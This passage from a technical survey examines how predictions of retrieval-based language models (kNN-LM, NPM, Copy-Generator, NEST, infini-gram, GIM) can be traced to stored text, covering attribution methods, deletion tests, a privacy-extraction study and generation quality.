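The method turns the documents into a datastore with one entry per token, whose key can be as short as the part of the sentence before that token. The query encodes the question and the answer up to the word being explained. The method finds the ten nearest entries and computes their Shapley values for a vote in which only the nearest entry counts. A sentence's credit is the sum of its tokens' values. An entry can get positive credit only if its token exactly matches the word being explained, so a sentence that supports the answer without using that word gets no positive credit for it.

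On 1,319 examples in which people had marked the passage behind each key word, the method chose the marked passage 92.5 percent of the time with Llama-3, compared with 83.9 percent for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. On 197 examples from another dataset, the figures were 82.2 and 70.8 percent. These tests measure agreement with human judgment, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard they concern plausibility. The language model could have used a different passage from the one people marked.

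One experiment tested faithfulness by removing the credited sentences from 1,000 news articles and measuring how far the log probability of the original summary fell. A larger drop means that the method had found text the model relied on.

| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal vectors | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| *TokenShapley* | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.91 |
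| ContextCite, 64 samples | 1.38 | 1.48 |

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the language model's output. With 64 samples, it found more influential sentences than *TokenShapley* did, which is unsurprising because it is fitted to the same quantity that the test measures. *TokenShapley* computes credit in a nearest-neighbor stand-in and doesn't measure how deletions change the language model's output. Still, removing the text it selects causes much larger drops than removing the text selected by the similarity method, so the stand-in finds text that matters to the language model.

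### When the deleted text is also training text

In the original WikiText-103 system, the base model had also trained on every stored passage, so deleting an entry does not remove the passage's influence on p_LM or on the search. The passage also still affects the keys of later entries from the same document, because the base model encoded those entries with the passage in their context.

Training the base model without the passage could easily change the final prediction more, through p_LM, than deleting the neighbor does. In the Paris example, the base model has three quarters of the weight, so if training without the passage lowered its probability for Paris from 0.40 to about 0.33, the final probability would drop by another 0.054, as much as it did when the neighbor was deleted.

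A full test would involve removing the passage and its near-copies from the training text, retraining the base model, re-encoding the remaining text and comparing predictions. Because training is partly random, the test would need several runs with the passage and several without it, plus runs that leave out random text of the same length. Ghorbani and Zou could retrain after every deletion because they used simple models and data from about 1,000 patients. For a transformer with 247 million weights, retraining is realistic only for a few passages or for large groups of them.

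### What happens when researchers delete in bulk

A short search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that deletes individual neighbors from a kNN-LM and measures the change in its predictions. Published experiments remove much more of the datastore, mostly for other purposes. Xu and colleagues, for instance, kept a random 5 percent of their datastore. This must have removed most of the passages that would have been neighbors, but the system still had lower perplexity than the base model alone.

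The most informative removals come from *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023). Huang, Gupta and colleagues built kNN-LMs from GPT-2 and the Enron collection of about 500,000 company emails. They placed the emails in the datastore, in the base model's training text, in both or in neither. They then prompted each system and counted how many of its 5,000 most suspicious outputs closely matched a real email.

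| Base model trained on the emails | Datastore | Emails recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0 |
| No | Emails | 591 |
| Yes | None | 620 |
| Yes | Emails | 656 |
| Yes | Wikipedia | 561 |

The weights and the datastore can each supply most of the recovered texts without the other. Removing the email datastore from the full system lowers the number of recovered texts by 36, using a base model that never saw the emails lowers it by 65, and doing both lowers it by 656. Removing only the datastore would therefore suggest that it contributed almost nothing, even though it accounts for every recovered text when the base model has never seen the emails.

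Huang and colleagues also replaced every phone number, email address and web link in the datastore. The full system had revealed 54 of these items before this. It still revealed between 16 and 23 afterwards, depending on the replacement, when the model that encoded the query had been trained on the original text. The researchers attribute this to the base model's own predictions. That model revealed 28 items without any datastore. When it too had been trained only on cleaned text, the count was 0 or 1.

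These experiments measure what an attacker can extract, not changes in the probability of one token. They still show that if the base model was trained on the stored text, deleting that text may have little effect either because it didn't matter or because the model's weights made up for its absence. Deletion is easier to interpret when the base model was not trained on the datastore, though even then other passages in the datastore can make up for the deleted text.

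### Erasing facts from a small model

One recent experiment avoids both copies and prior training. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) describes a model that predicts text one byte at a time and keeps what it has just read in a separate memory, a single vector of 2,048 numbers. To store something, the program combines a vector for the last few bytes with a vector for the byte that followed, and adds the result to the memory. Because the memory is a sum of these results, subtracting one erases it.

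Fountzoulas planted five facts, each a random key and a value of six bytes, in meaningless filler text and then asked the model for one of the values. With 512-byte inputs, the model got 82.5 percent of the value bytes right. After he erased the fact in question, accuracy on it fell to 4.3 percent, close to the chance level of 3.8 percent, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1 percent. The results were nearly the same for inputs four times as long.

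He then used erasure to trace outputs to their sources. For every correct byte, he erased each fact in turn and recorded how much the byte's score (before conversion to a probability) fell. The fact whose erasure caused the largest drop was always the true source. In about 95 percent of cases, the model would not have produced the right byte without the memory.

The task avoids the problems that complicate deletion in a kNN-LM. Each fact occurs once, so no copy can replace it, and its content is random, so the trained weights cannot supply it. There is also no search, so erasing one fact does not bring another into the calculation. The models in this single-author preprint have between 0.2 and 3.4 million parameters, at most about a seventieth the size of the original kNN-LM's base model. Fountzoulas, who has filed a provisional patent on the memory, tested erasure only on planted facts.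 The memory helped little when he attached it to a model that predicts whole words of ordinary text. He suggests this is because a repeated word seldom follows exactly the same words as before, so the stored key no longer matches.

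## Models built to draw more of their output from stored text

The base model contributes to every kNN-LM prediction and can compensate for a deleted passage, so a retrieved passage is rarely the whole explanation. One response is to reduce the base model's role. Since 2022, researchers have built models that copy whole phrases from stored documents, a model that can produce words only by such copying, and models that look for matching words instead of nearby vectors. Some researchers mainly wanted faster generation or better handling of rare words, but each design also changes which parts of a prediction a reader can check.

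The simplest change would be to set λ to 1, so that predictions depend only on the neighbors. Shi and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 large on nine classification tasks. The base model with calibrated outputs averaged 68.3 percent, the mixture averaged 73.4, and the neighbors alone averaged 49.3. On most of the two-answer tasks, the neighbors alone did about as well as guessing. Min, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*, took this as a sign that adding search to an already trained model has limits, and trained an encoder specifically for search.

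### Filling a blank with a stored phrase

Their model, NPM, fills a blank in a text and can read the words on both sides of it. It has no output layer with a fixed vocabulary. Every phrase it produces comes from a reference corpus, in four steps:

1. The encoder, a transformer with 354 million weights, computes a vector for every token in the corpus.
2. Two markers replace the blank, one for the start of the missing phrase and one for its end, and the encoder computes a vector for each.
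3. The program searches the corpus for tokens close to the start vector and, separately, for tokens close to the end vector.
4. It scores the phrases that these tokens begin and end, and fills the blank with the highest-scoring phrase.

The score of a phrase v is

score(v) = Σ [exp(s(q_start, cᵢ)) + exp(s(q_end, cⱼ))], summed over the places where v runs from token i to token j

Here q_start and q_end are the two query vectors, cᵢ and cⱼ are the vectors of corpus tokens, and s is an inner product divided by a constant. To train the encoder, Min and colleagues hid phrases that also occurred in other texts in the same training batch. If the hidden phrase was "the Seattle Seahawks", training moved the start vector toward the vector of the phrase's first token elsewhere in the batch and away from those of other tokens. It did the same for the end vector, using the phrase's last token.

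NPM's retrieval share is always 100 percent because only retrieved text can contribute to its output. But a single passage may not explain a prediction, because NPM scores a phrase by adding up its matches across all the places where it occurs. A common phrase can therefore score highest through many moderate matches, none of which would look convincing alone.

A passage may also fail to support the claim a word is used to make, even when the word certainly came from that passage. In one of the paper's examples, the blank follows "Hagios Demetrios is located in", and NPM fills it with "Thessaloniki" from a passage about that church. The printed part of the passage calls Saint Demetrius the patron saint of Thessaloniki but doesn't state where the church is. The encoder connected the city's patron saint with the location of his church, and its weights don't show how.

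Removing the base model's own prediction did not reduce accuracy on the nine classification tasks. NPM averaged 76.4 percent, compared with 72.1 for RoBERTa, whose architecture and initial weights it used. One reason may be that the new training made the encoder better at distinguishing contexts. RoBERTa gives similar vectors to "cheap" meaning inexpensive and "cheap" meaning badly made, while NPM separates them and retrieves a review that uses the word in the right sense.

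The best evidence that the stored text matters comes from an experiment in which Min and colleagues replaced the whole corpus. They trained the encoder on text from 2019 and tested it on facts, some of which had changed by 2022. With the 2019 Wikipedia as the corpus, NPM answered 2.9 percent of the questions about changed facts correctly. With the 2022 Wikipedia and the same weights, it answered 17.5 percent correctly. Its score on unchanged facts rose only from 18.9 to 19.5 percent. The encoder had never trained on the new text, so its weights could not have supplied the new facts.

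For questions with open-ended answers, NPM searches only three passages rather than the whole corpus. BM25, a standard ranking formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question, picks the passages, and the encoder chooses a phrase from them. Without BM25, the score on one set of factual questions fell from 34.5 to 16.1, so more than half of the accuracy depended on a filter that a reader could check by comparing words. Min and colleagues think that the two kinds of search find different things, and that searching three passages exactly works better than searching everything approximately.

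NPM's main limitation is that it can't readily write text, because its encoder is built to use words on both sides of the blank. It is also slower than a network of the same size. On one classification task, it handled 7.6 queries per second, compared with 36.4 for RoBERTa. The vectors for 810 million tokens of Wikipedia took up 1.4 terabytes on disk, or about 1,700 bytes per token.

### Writing text from copied phrases

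*Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applied copying to open-ended writing. Its model, Copy-Generator, extends a text one phrase at a time. A network built like GPT-2 turns the text so far into a vector. A second network, based on the BERT encoder, encodes the stored documents in advance, and any phrase in them can be given a vector by joining the vectors of its first and last tokens. The probability of choosing a phrase grows exponentially with the inner product of its vector and the text's vector.

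A document search first narrows the collection to 1,024 documents, which contain about 950,000 candidate phrases on average. The candidates also include the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's ordinary vocabulary, for cases where no stored phrase fits. The ordinary output layer therefore competes with the stored phrases instead of being averaged with them.

This gives copied words a more definite source than a kNN-LM can. Each occurrence of a phrase is a separate candidate with its own vector, and the model selects one, which the reader can then look up. But removing the chosen document could leave the generated text unchanged if other documents contain the same words, as with near-copies in a kNN-LM's datastore.

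In the paper's example, a text about the film *Dune*, Copy-Generator copies three phrases from documents, one each on the release date, reception and premiere. It takes "Before", "that" and a comma from the ordinary vocabulary. Those three tokens put the premiere before the release, so the order of events comes from the network, even though each date has a source. The copied phrase about reception, "and was extremely well-received by critics and audiences", doesn't name a film, so a reader would have to open its source to find out which film it described.

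Many of the copied phrases are also very short. Single tokens made up 58 percent of the model's phrases when it always chose the highest-scoring phrase, and 43 percent when it sampled from the likely phrases. Their share of all tokens was lower, about 32 and 20 percent, because the other phrases were longer. The counts combine single tokens copied from documents with those from the ordinary vocabulary, but the difference may matter little to a reader, because linking the word "the" to a particular document explains hardly anything.

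Copying did not make the text worse by the measures Lan and colleagues used. All figures in this table are for sampled text on WikiText-103. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with human-written ones, and a higher score is better. Diversity falls when a text repeats itself.

| Model | MAUVE | Diversity | Seconds to complete the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 23.43 | 93.22 | 1.48 |
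| kNN-LM | 22.50 | 95.80 | 10.42 |
| Copy-Generator | 26.14 | 89.07 | 1.54 |

Human judges preferred Copy-Generator's text for 48 of 100 prompts and the GPT-2 model's for 28. But Copy-Generator had twice as many weights (248 million against 124 million), so part of its advantage may come from its size. Lan and colleagues didn't report perplexity because their model doesn't compute probabilities over a fixed vocabulary. The model can also produce the same text in several ways (as one long phrase, as two shorter ones or token by token), which makes the text's probability hard to calculate.

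Replacing the collection works here too. Lan and colleagues trained the model on Wikipedia, then gave it legal documents to copy from and tested it on legal text. Without further training, it scored 28.14 on MAUVE, compared with 26.85 for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the legal documents.

### NEST: a kNN-LM that copies when retrieval looks reliable

In *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the base model and the mixture but let the system copy whole stretches of text. They tested the method, called NEST, with Meta's Llama-2-Chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which are far larger than the base models in most kNN-LM experiments.

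NEST first searches 33 million Wikipedia passages with a combination of BM25 and a learned retriever, using only the user's input as the query, and keeps 40 passages. The base model then encodes these passages into a small temporary datastore, and the system finds the 1,024 nearest entries at each generation step. Each passage has fewer than 200 tokens, so the datastore has fewer than 8,000 entries, and more than an eighth of them contribute to the prediction at every step. The passage search therefore has a lot of influence, because it determines which documents the system can quote before generation begins.

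**Mixing.** NEST sets λ anew for each token by comparing the distance of the nearest neighbor with that of the farthest of the 1,024. Call the ratio of these distances r. For tasks based on Wikipedia, the weight of the retrieval distribution is

λ = σ((0.3 − r) / 0.1)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (In the paper, λ stands for the base model's weight, which is one minus this value.) If the nearest neighbor is half as far away as the farthest, λ is 0.12. If it is a tenth as far away, λ is 0.88. A neighbor that stands out from the rest thus gets the vote more weight, and a reader can follow this rule from the list of distances.

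**Choosing a span.** The system picks the most probable token from the mixture. If λ is below 0.5, it outputs only that token. Otherwise, it finds the strongest neighbor with that token and proposes the 64-token span that begins there. The system can therefore copy a span only if the nearest neighbor is no more than 30 percent as far away as the farthest.

**Accepting it.** The mixture then gives a probability to each token in the proposed stretch. In the version that Li and colleagues describe for deterministic output, the system keeps a copied token as long as

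p(copied token) > (γ / 2) × p(most probable token)

where γ is a leniency setting between 0 and 1. At the first token that fails, the system discards the rest of the stretch and picks a token from the mixture instead. If the whole stretch passes, it goes on copying from the same document.

The leniency setting, γ, strongly affects which copied tokens are kept. Li and colleagues set it to 0.05 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a copied token was kept even if it was almost 40 times less probable than the top choice. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they set it to 0.0005, which raised the limit to 4,000 times.

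Because of this rule, the retrieval share does not always show how much a word depended on the retrieved document. Within a copied stretch, a word may have a very low probability under the mixture and appear in the output only because it came next in the document. In that case, copying produced the word, whatever the retrieval share. The base model still influences where copying starts and stops. Outside copied stretches, NEST is an ordinary kNN-LM with a variable λ, and retrieval supplements the base model's predictions.

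### How much of NEST's output has a source

Li and colleagues measured the percentage of output tokens taken from the corpus and the average length of a continuous stretch from one document. In the rows marked "with prompt", the system also placed three retrieved passages in the base model's input. The last column is calculated from the leniency settings.

| System | Answers to questions | Biographies | Probability limit |
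|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 7 billion | 93.4%, 18.4 tokens | 95.5%, 27.9 tokens | 4,000 times |
| NEST, 13 billion | 52.4%, 4.4 tokens | 53.9%, 10.6 tokens | 400 times |
| NEST, 70 billion | 58.8%, 4.3 tokens | 58.6%, 7.0 tokens | 40 times |
| With prompt, 7 billion | 77.5%, 3.1 tokens | 50.3%, 5.1 tokens | 4 times |
| With prompt, 13 billion | 33.2%, 3.0 tokens | 48.5%, 5.9 tokens | 4 times |
| With prompt, 70 billion | 44.9%, 3.9 tokens | 80.7%, 11.0 tokens | 4 times |

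The smallest model has the most traceable text, probably in large part because its settings accept almost any copied token. Other factors also matter, since the three systems with the same limit differ widely in how much of their text is traceable.

A model can take most of its tokens from stored text and still write inaccurately. For the biographies, Li and colleagues used FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and measures how many are supported, with a penalty for short texts. The 7-billion-parameter NEST took 95.5 percent of its tokens from Wikipedia and scored 38.9. The same model with passages in its prompt took 50.3 percent from Wikipedia and scored 55.1. Copied sentences can be about another person, or can combine to form a claim that appears in no source. Li and colleagues acknowledge that factual errors can still occur if the search finds the wrong passages or tokens.

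They also write that the reference for a copied statement "is accurate since it is directly taken from the corpus". The reference does correctly identify where the copied words came from. But in the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, the average copied stretch was about four tokens long, which is seldom enough for a whole statement.

### What NEST gains and loses

The following results are for the 70-billion-parameter model. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated continuation shares with the real one. The question-answering figure is an average over four datasets.

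| System | Perplexity, WikiText-103 | ROUGE-1, WikiText-103 | Questions answered | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 9.9 | 22.9 | 44.1% | 34.2 |
| kNN-LM | 7.1 | 26.1 | 44.9% | 36.1 |
| NEST | 6.3 | 32.6 | 45.2% | 41.6 |
| Passages in the prompt | 5.3 | 40.5 | 49.9% | 52.9 |
| NEST with prompt | 4.8 | 40.2 | 49.8% | 59.2 |

NEST did better than the kNN-LM on all four measures, though barely on question answering. The WikiText-103 columns may favor every system with retrieval. The corpus was a 2021 copy of Wikipedia and the test texts are Wikipedia articles, so these systems may have been able to retrieve some of the text they were supposed to continue.

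Putting passages in the prompt scored higher than NEST on every task in the table, and combining the two worked best for biographies. A designer who wants the highest scores will therefore let the base model read the passages. When the two methods are combined, the copied stretches still have definite sources, but the passages also influence the remaining words through the network's layers, and that influence can't be split into a sum of contributions from each passage. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, however, passages in the prompt lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score, while NEST left it about the same.

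Copying also saved time, because the base model can check many proposed tokens at once. NEST made the 70-billion-parameter model 1.8 times as fast, although the comparison used an implementation of the base model that was not optimized for speed.

Li and colleagues added the components one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter kNN-LM to separate their effects. Setting λ by the ratio of distances raised the biography score from 34.8 to 41.6. Proposing spans left it at 41.6, and checking them before acceptance raised it to 46.8. Copying whole spans gives the text longer continuous sources, but it did not by itself improve the biography score. NEST may even be less fluent than the kNN-LM at this size. Its MAUVE score on WikiText-103 was 73.2, compared with 82.5 for the kNN-LM and 58.8 for the base model.

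### Exact matches of any length

NPM, Copy-Generator and NEST make the source of a word more definite, but all of them rely on a network to decide which stored text fits. *Infini-gram* takes the network out of this decision. It looks for the longest run of words at the end of the current text that also occurs somewhere in the reference text, and counts what followed:

p(y|x) = (times the run occurs followed by y) / (times the run occurs)

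Anyone with a text search could repeat the calculation. The explanation is complete once the reader has the run of words and the list of places where it occurs, because there are no vectors whose closeness also needs explaining. The calculation uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the reference text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are listed together. The index takes 7 bytes per token, compared with about 1,700 for NPM's vectors, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

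The method used 360 billion tokens of reference text, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. It gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a model that used only the last four tokens. Accuracy rose with the length of the match and exceeded 75 percent when at least 15 tokens matched.

The median match was much shorter, at six tokens, and earlier text does not affect the count. The match is therefore easy to check but often explains little, since two texts that share six tokens may be about different things. According to the paper, the method is good at finishing common phrases and names that have already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It is not very good at predicting the first token of a name, which is often the token that determines the fact and the one a reader would most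 want a source for.

Deleting a source can have abrupt effects with this method. If the longest run occurs only once in the reference text, removing the document that contains it makes the method fall back on a shorter run, which may occur in thousands of unrelated places with different continuations. In a kNN-LM, by contrast, the deleted neighbor's weight shifts to the next neighbors.

Infini-gram needs a neural model because its counts give many tokens a probability of zero, and it mixes the two in the same way as a kNN-LM. It uses one weight when the matched run has only one continuation in the reference text and another when it has several. Mixing in the counts lowered the test perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 4.65 to 4.20 with 360 billion tokens of reference text, and to 3.95 with 1.8 trillion. The matched text supplements a strong network, so a reader still needs the retrieval share to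 know how much that text contributed to a given word.

The paper also compares infini-gram with a kNN-LM, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model from the *SILO Language Models* experiments. On Wikipedia validation text, a vector datastore lowered perplexity from 18.93 to 14.10, and infini-gram lowered it to 12.36. The comparison is uneven because the vector datastores held at most 1.2 billion tokens. Still, one advantage of exact matching is that it needs less storage, and here the more transparent method also predicted better.

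This advantage doesn't extend to generating text. In preliminary experiments, the counts sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, which made the text digress. According to the paper, the combined model might harm open-ended generation and is not ready to replace neural language models.

### Combining exact and approximate matches

Exact matching fails when a text expresses the same thing in slightly different words. A more recent design tries to handle such cases while keeping the matching visible. It is named after induction heads, which are parts of a transformer's attention mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as searching the input for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the probability of the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely when "Harry" appears again.

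Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) built this behavior as a separate component, the Generalized Induction-Head Model (GIM). It searches the input for sequences similar to the latest words. Some matches are exact, as in infini-gram, and others are approximate, scored by a neural measure of similarity. Every match comes from the input, so the reader already has the source and its surrounding text, but this kind of matching cannot add a fact that the input doesn't contain.

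*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* reports that GIM improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models. The paper says GIM significantly narrows the gap with ordinary models, which means it still predicts less accurately than a large transformer.

With approximate matches, a reader can see which earlier sequence the model used but not why the neural measure scored it as similar. The checks for shared words and subjects are therefore as useful here as for a kNN-LM's neighbors. An interface could also mark the exact matches, since those need no further explanation.

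Other researchers have added matching to ordinary networks instead of building a separate model. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes inserting attention heads that search the input for earlier occurrences of the last few tokens. This lowered perplexity by 6.7 percent in a 340-million-parameter transformer. The rest of the network still processes what these heads find, so their matches only partly explain the prediction.

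Ordinary transformers may do something similar without any such addition. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that two attention layers can compare the current context with every earlier one in the input, count the positions at which they match, and combine the tokens that followed, with weights that depend exponentially on the number of matches. This closely resembles a kNN-LM's vote, except that the weights depend on matching positions instead of distance. The proof concerns sequences generated by simple rules and shows what such layers can compute, not what a trained language model does. But it means that a base model could also be predicting from similar contexts in its own input, which would not appear in the list of retrieved neighbors.

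### Comparing the designs

| Model | Where its words come from | What a network decides unseen | Role of the displayed source | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPM | Stored phrases only | Which phrase fits the blank | Mechanism | No free writing; slower than a network of its size |
| Copy-Generator | Stored phrases and an ordinary vocabulary | Which documents and phrases fit, and how to join them | Mechanism for copied phrases | More repetition in sampled text than GPT-2 |
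| NEST | Copied spans and a kNN-LM mixture | Much of the search, and where copying starts and stops | Mechanism in copied spans, addition elsewhere | Usually less accurate than passages in the prompt |
| Infini-gram with a neural model | Exact counts and a neural prediction | Nothing in the matching; all of the neural prediction | Addition | Irrelevant words in free writing |
| GIM | Continuations of similar sequences in the input | Which inexact matches count as similar | Mechanism | Less accurate than ordinary models |

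Which of the earlier checks a developer still has to run depends on the design. With NPM, there is no need to calculate the retrieval share, but comparing the neighbors with the query matters more than in a kNN-LM, because the encoder's similarity scores determine the entire output. With infini-gram, the reason for a match is clear, but a developer still has to check how much of the probability came from the neural model. For Copy-Generator and NEST, a developer should mark where the copied phrases begin and end and test the words between them separately, since those words can contain claims found in none of the sources.

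All of these models except infini-gram use a trained network in the matching, and infini-gram needs one for its predictions. A useful test for every design with an external collection is therefore to replace the stored text while keeping the weights, as Min and colleagues did. Answers that change to match the new text came from the collection, while those that stay the same when the text no longer supports them came from the weights.

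## Following the explanation through a generated passage

The retrieval share and the deletion effect describe a single token, but readers usually want an explanation of a sentence or a whole answer. A kNN-LM searches its datastore for every token it writes. With 1,024 neighbors per search, a 256-token continuation draws on 262,144 retrieved entries, which may come from thousands of documents. Each query also includes the words the model has already written, so if one of them is wrong, the next search returns stored contexts that resemble the wrong text.

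### Lower perplexity without better writing

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether retrieval improves text that a model writes itself. They gave each system the first 128 tokens of each of 5,000 passages from the WikiText-103 validation text and had it write the next 256. One system used GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on WikiText-103. Another was the original kNN-LM. The third was TRIME, a 247-million-parameter model that learns to use retrieval during training. All three datastores held the WikiText-103 training text. Each cell of the table gives the figure without the datastore, then the figure with it.

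| System | Perplexity on human text | MAUVE | Overlap of names | GPT-3 perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14.8 → 12.6 | 77.7 → 79.2 | 14.2 → 13.1 | 13.1 → 14.8 |
| Original kNN-LM | 17.96 → 16.06 | 89.5 → 90.7 | 12.1 → 9.8 | 20.4 → 28.9 |
| TRIME | 17.0 → 15.5 | 90.6 → 87.3 | 11.3 → 9.8 | 22.2 → 23.8 |

Retrieval lowered perplexity on human-written text in every case, but MAUVE, which compares generated texts with human ones, barely rose for two systems and fell for TRIME. The overlap of names measures how well the people, places and organizations in the generated text match those in the real continuation. It fell for all three systems, although names are where a reader might most expect a datastore to help. The measure is strict, since a sensible continuation can mention different people. GPT-3, a larger model, predicted the text written with retrieval less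 accurately (last column).

Changing how the system picks tokens from its probabilities made little difference. When GPT-2 small sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, MAUVE was 87.1 without retrieval and 87.5 with it. On PG-19, the collection of books, MAUVE rose from 8.0 to 9.3 with retrieval, but three other measures of quality got worse. PG-19 is a weaker test because retrieval had lowered perplexity there only from 28.9 to 28.2.

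Wang and colleagues also hired three English teachers and editors, who each compared 45 pairs of continuations. These evaluators preferred the base model's text 51 percent of the time and the kNN-LM's 49 percent. All three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs, and they found 37 percent of the decisions difficult. With so few pairs and so little agreement, the test could have missed a modest difference in quality.

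The paper's stated limitations are that its datastores held only about 100 million tokens, that it did not cover every configuration, and that models stronger than GPT-2 would be easier to judge. In the later NEST experiments, by contrast, a kNN-LM built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model scored much higher on MAUVE than the base model alone, though its corpus may have contained the test articles.

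### Most tokens lose probability

To find out why lower perplexity did not lead to better generated text, Wang and colleagues compared the probability of each correct token with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised the probability for 42 percent of tokens and lowered it for 58 percent. For verbs, pronouns and adjectives, it raised the probability less than 40 percent of the time.

As with rare words, perplexity can improve anyway because a few gains are very large. At λ = 0.25, one token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.26 outweighs eleven tokens that each lose a quarter of their probability. Wang and colleagues suggest that, over a long generated text, the many small losses cancel out the few large gains.

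In one of their examples, a passage on a racing driver breaks off after "It took the team until the middle of the season", and the next word is "to". The base model gave "to" a probability of 0.78, and mixing in the neighbors lowered this to 0.64. The neighbors had a weight of λ = 0.25, so they must have given "to" only about 0.22 and put the rest of their probability on other words. "To" still ranked first, but the neighbors supplied only about 9 percent of its final probability.

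Retrieval can lower the probability of the correct token even when most of the vote supports it. This happens, for example, if the base model gives the token 0.95 and the neighbors give it 0.90. The 58 percent therefore does not show that most of the vote went to wrong words that often. Wang and colleagues measured these percentages on human-written text, where there is a correct next token. Generated text has none, so a developer can report only whether retrieval raised or lowered the probability of the token the system chose.

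### Searching with the model's own words

Wang and colleagues then measured the entropy of the neighbors' vote and of the base model's prediction, which is how evenly each spreads probability over the vocabulary. As the generated text grew longer, the vote's entropy rose faster than the base model's. The vote therefore tends to be less certain late in a generated passage, and a few displayed neighbors may account for less of it.

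Their proposed reason is that the system has to search with its own generated text, which drifts away from the human-written contexts in the datastore as errors accumulate. They also suspect that retrieval makes errors harder to recover from. A language model can often return to sensible text after a bad word by relying on the most recent context, but the neighbors of a garbled context may make a garbled continuation more likely. One kNN-LM continuation about a guerrilla group called ZIPRA confuses it with "ZAPU" and then prints the heading "ZAPU retreat" twice.

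Both explanations are hypotheses. The vote might also become less certain because the context is longer, or because later parts of a text allow more continuations. A developer could check this by measuring the same entropies at the same positions in human-written continuations. If the gap grows only in generated text, the model's own words are the likely cause.

A single retrieved token can also change the text that follows. Geng and colleagues asked a system which heavy bomber, first introduced in 1938, is kept at an airport in Texas. The base model alone correctly answered "The B-17 Flying Fortress", but the kNN-LM answered "The B-25 Mitchell". Two of the three neighbors printed in the paper end in "B-" and continue with "25". One is about an air show and the other suggests flying somewhere for lunch. Once the system had written "25", "Mitchell" was the natural next word, and the base model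 could probably have supplied it without retrieval. A low retrieval share for "Mitchell" would therefore not show that the word followed from a retrieved number.

The deletion test can measure this kind of dependence if the developer also has the system rewrite the rest of the passage. If the existing text stays fixed, deleting the neighbors that carried "25" would hardly affect "Mitchell", because "B-25" would still be in the context. If the system instead continues from "B-" without those neighbors, it may write "17" and then "Flying Fortress". When the system picks tokens at random, the developer has to generate many continuations with and without the neighbors and compare how often each answer appears.

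### Answers that combine several facts

Geng and colleagues tested kNN-LMs on 20 tasks. Nine are classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, which they expected a system to solve by matching patterns. The other eleven require reasoning, and include science exams, common sense, arithmetic and questions that combine several facts. The table gives average scores, calculated from their published results, for their 610-million-token datastore of Wikipedia, news and reviews.

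| Base model | Classification, alone | With datastore | Reasoning, alone | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71.3 | 72.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.4 | 73.5 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.1 | 72.8 | 47.2 | 46.9 |

On the reasoning tasks, retrieval lowered the score in 27 of the 33 combinations of model and task. The losses were mostly small, partly because λ was only 0.1 or 0.2. On the two sets of questions written from Wikipedia articles, Geng and colleagues describe a three-point decrease, but in their tables no model lost more than 0.7 points with this datastore. The gain on classification is even less certain. Cao and colleagues ran the same nine tasks and measured an average of 67.45 percent without a datastore and 67.24 percent with one.

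In a search over values of λ, the one that gave the correct answers the highest probability was 0.09, 0.19 and 0.22 on three sets of reviews. On three sets of questions that call for reasoning, it was zero, which means the predictions were best without the neighbors.

One question shows why the vote is poorly suited to combining facts. It asks which two rivers meet at the town where Copsi went to live when he became earl of Northumbria. Two retrieved passages together contain the answer. One says that William the Conqueror sent Copsi back to York, and the other says that York lies where the Ouse and the Foss meet. A third passage is about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, and its next word is "founded". The neighbors gave "Ouse" a probability of 0.04 and "founded" 0.15, while the base model gave them 0.02 and 0.01. Averaging the two sets of probabilities gives 0.03 for "Ouse" and 0.08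 for "founded", so the irrelevant word ranked above the correct one.

Each neighbor adds only to the probability of its own next token, so one passage can't serve as a premise for another in the vote. A reader who saw the first two passages next to the answer "Ouse" would still assume that the system had reasoned from one to the other. The passage about Copsi doesn't mention the Ouse, so it adds nothing to that word's probability, and deleting it would raise the probability slightly by shifting its weight to other neighbors. The answer depends on a fact in this passage, yet the passage looks irrelevant when judged by its contribution and harmful when judged by the effect of deleting it.

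Any combining of the two passages has to happen in the base model or in the generated text. If the system first writes that Copsi went to live in York, it can get "York" from the passage about Copsi, and the next queries will contain that name. The passage about York's rivers is then a likely neighbor when the system predicts "Ouse". Each passage explains one token, and the word "York" in the generated text connects them. An explanation of the whole answer should include both neighbors and the fact that the second search depended on the result of the first.

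The search may also miss some of the facts. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) tested a kNN-LM of about 250 million parameters on questions that each came with up to 25 short statements, of which up to 12 were necessary for the answer. A kNN-LM stores each statement as a series of entries, one for nearly every word, so a few statements can account for many of the neighbors. Even when the model retrieved 100 entries, they covered only about 97 percent of the necessary statements.

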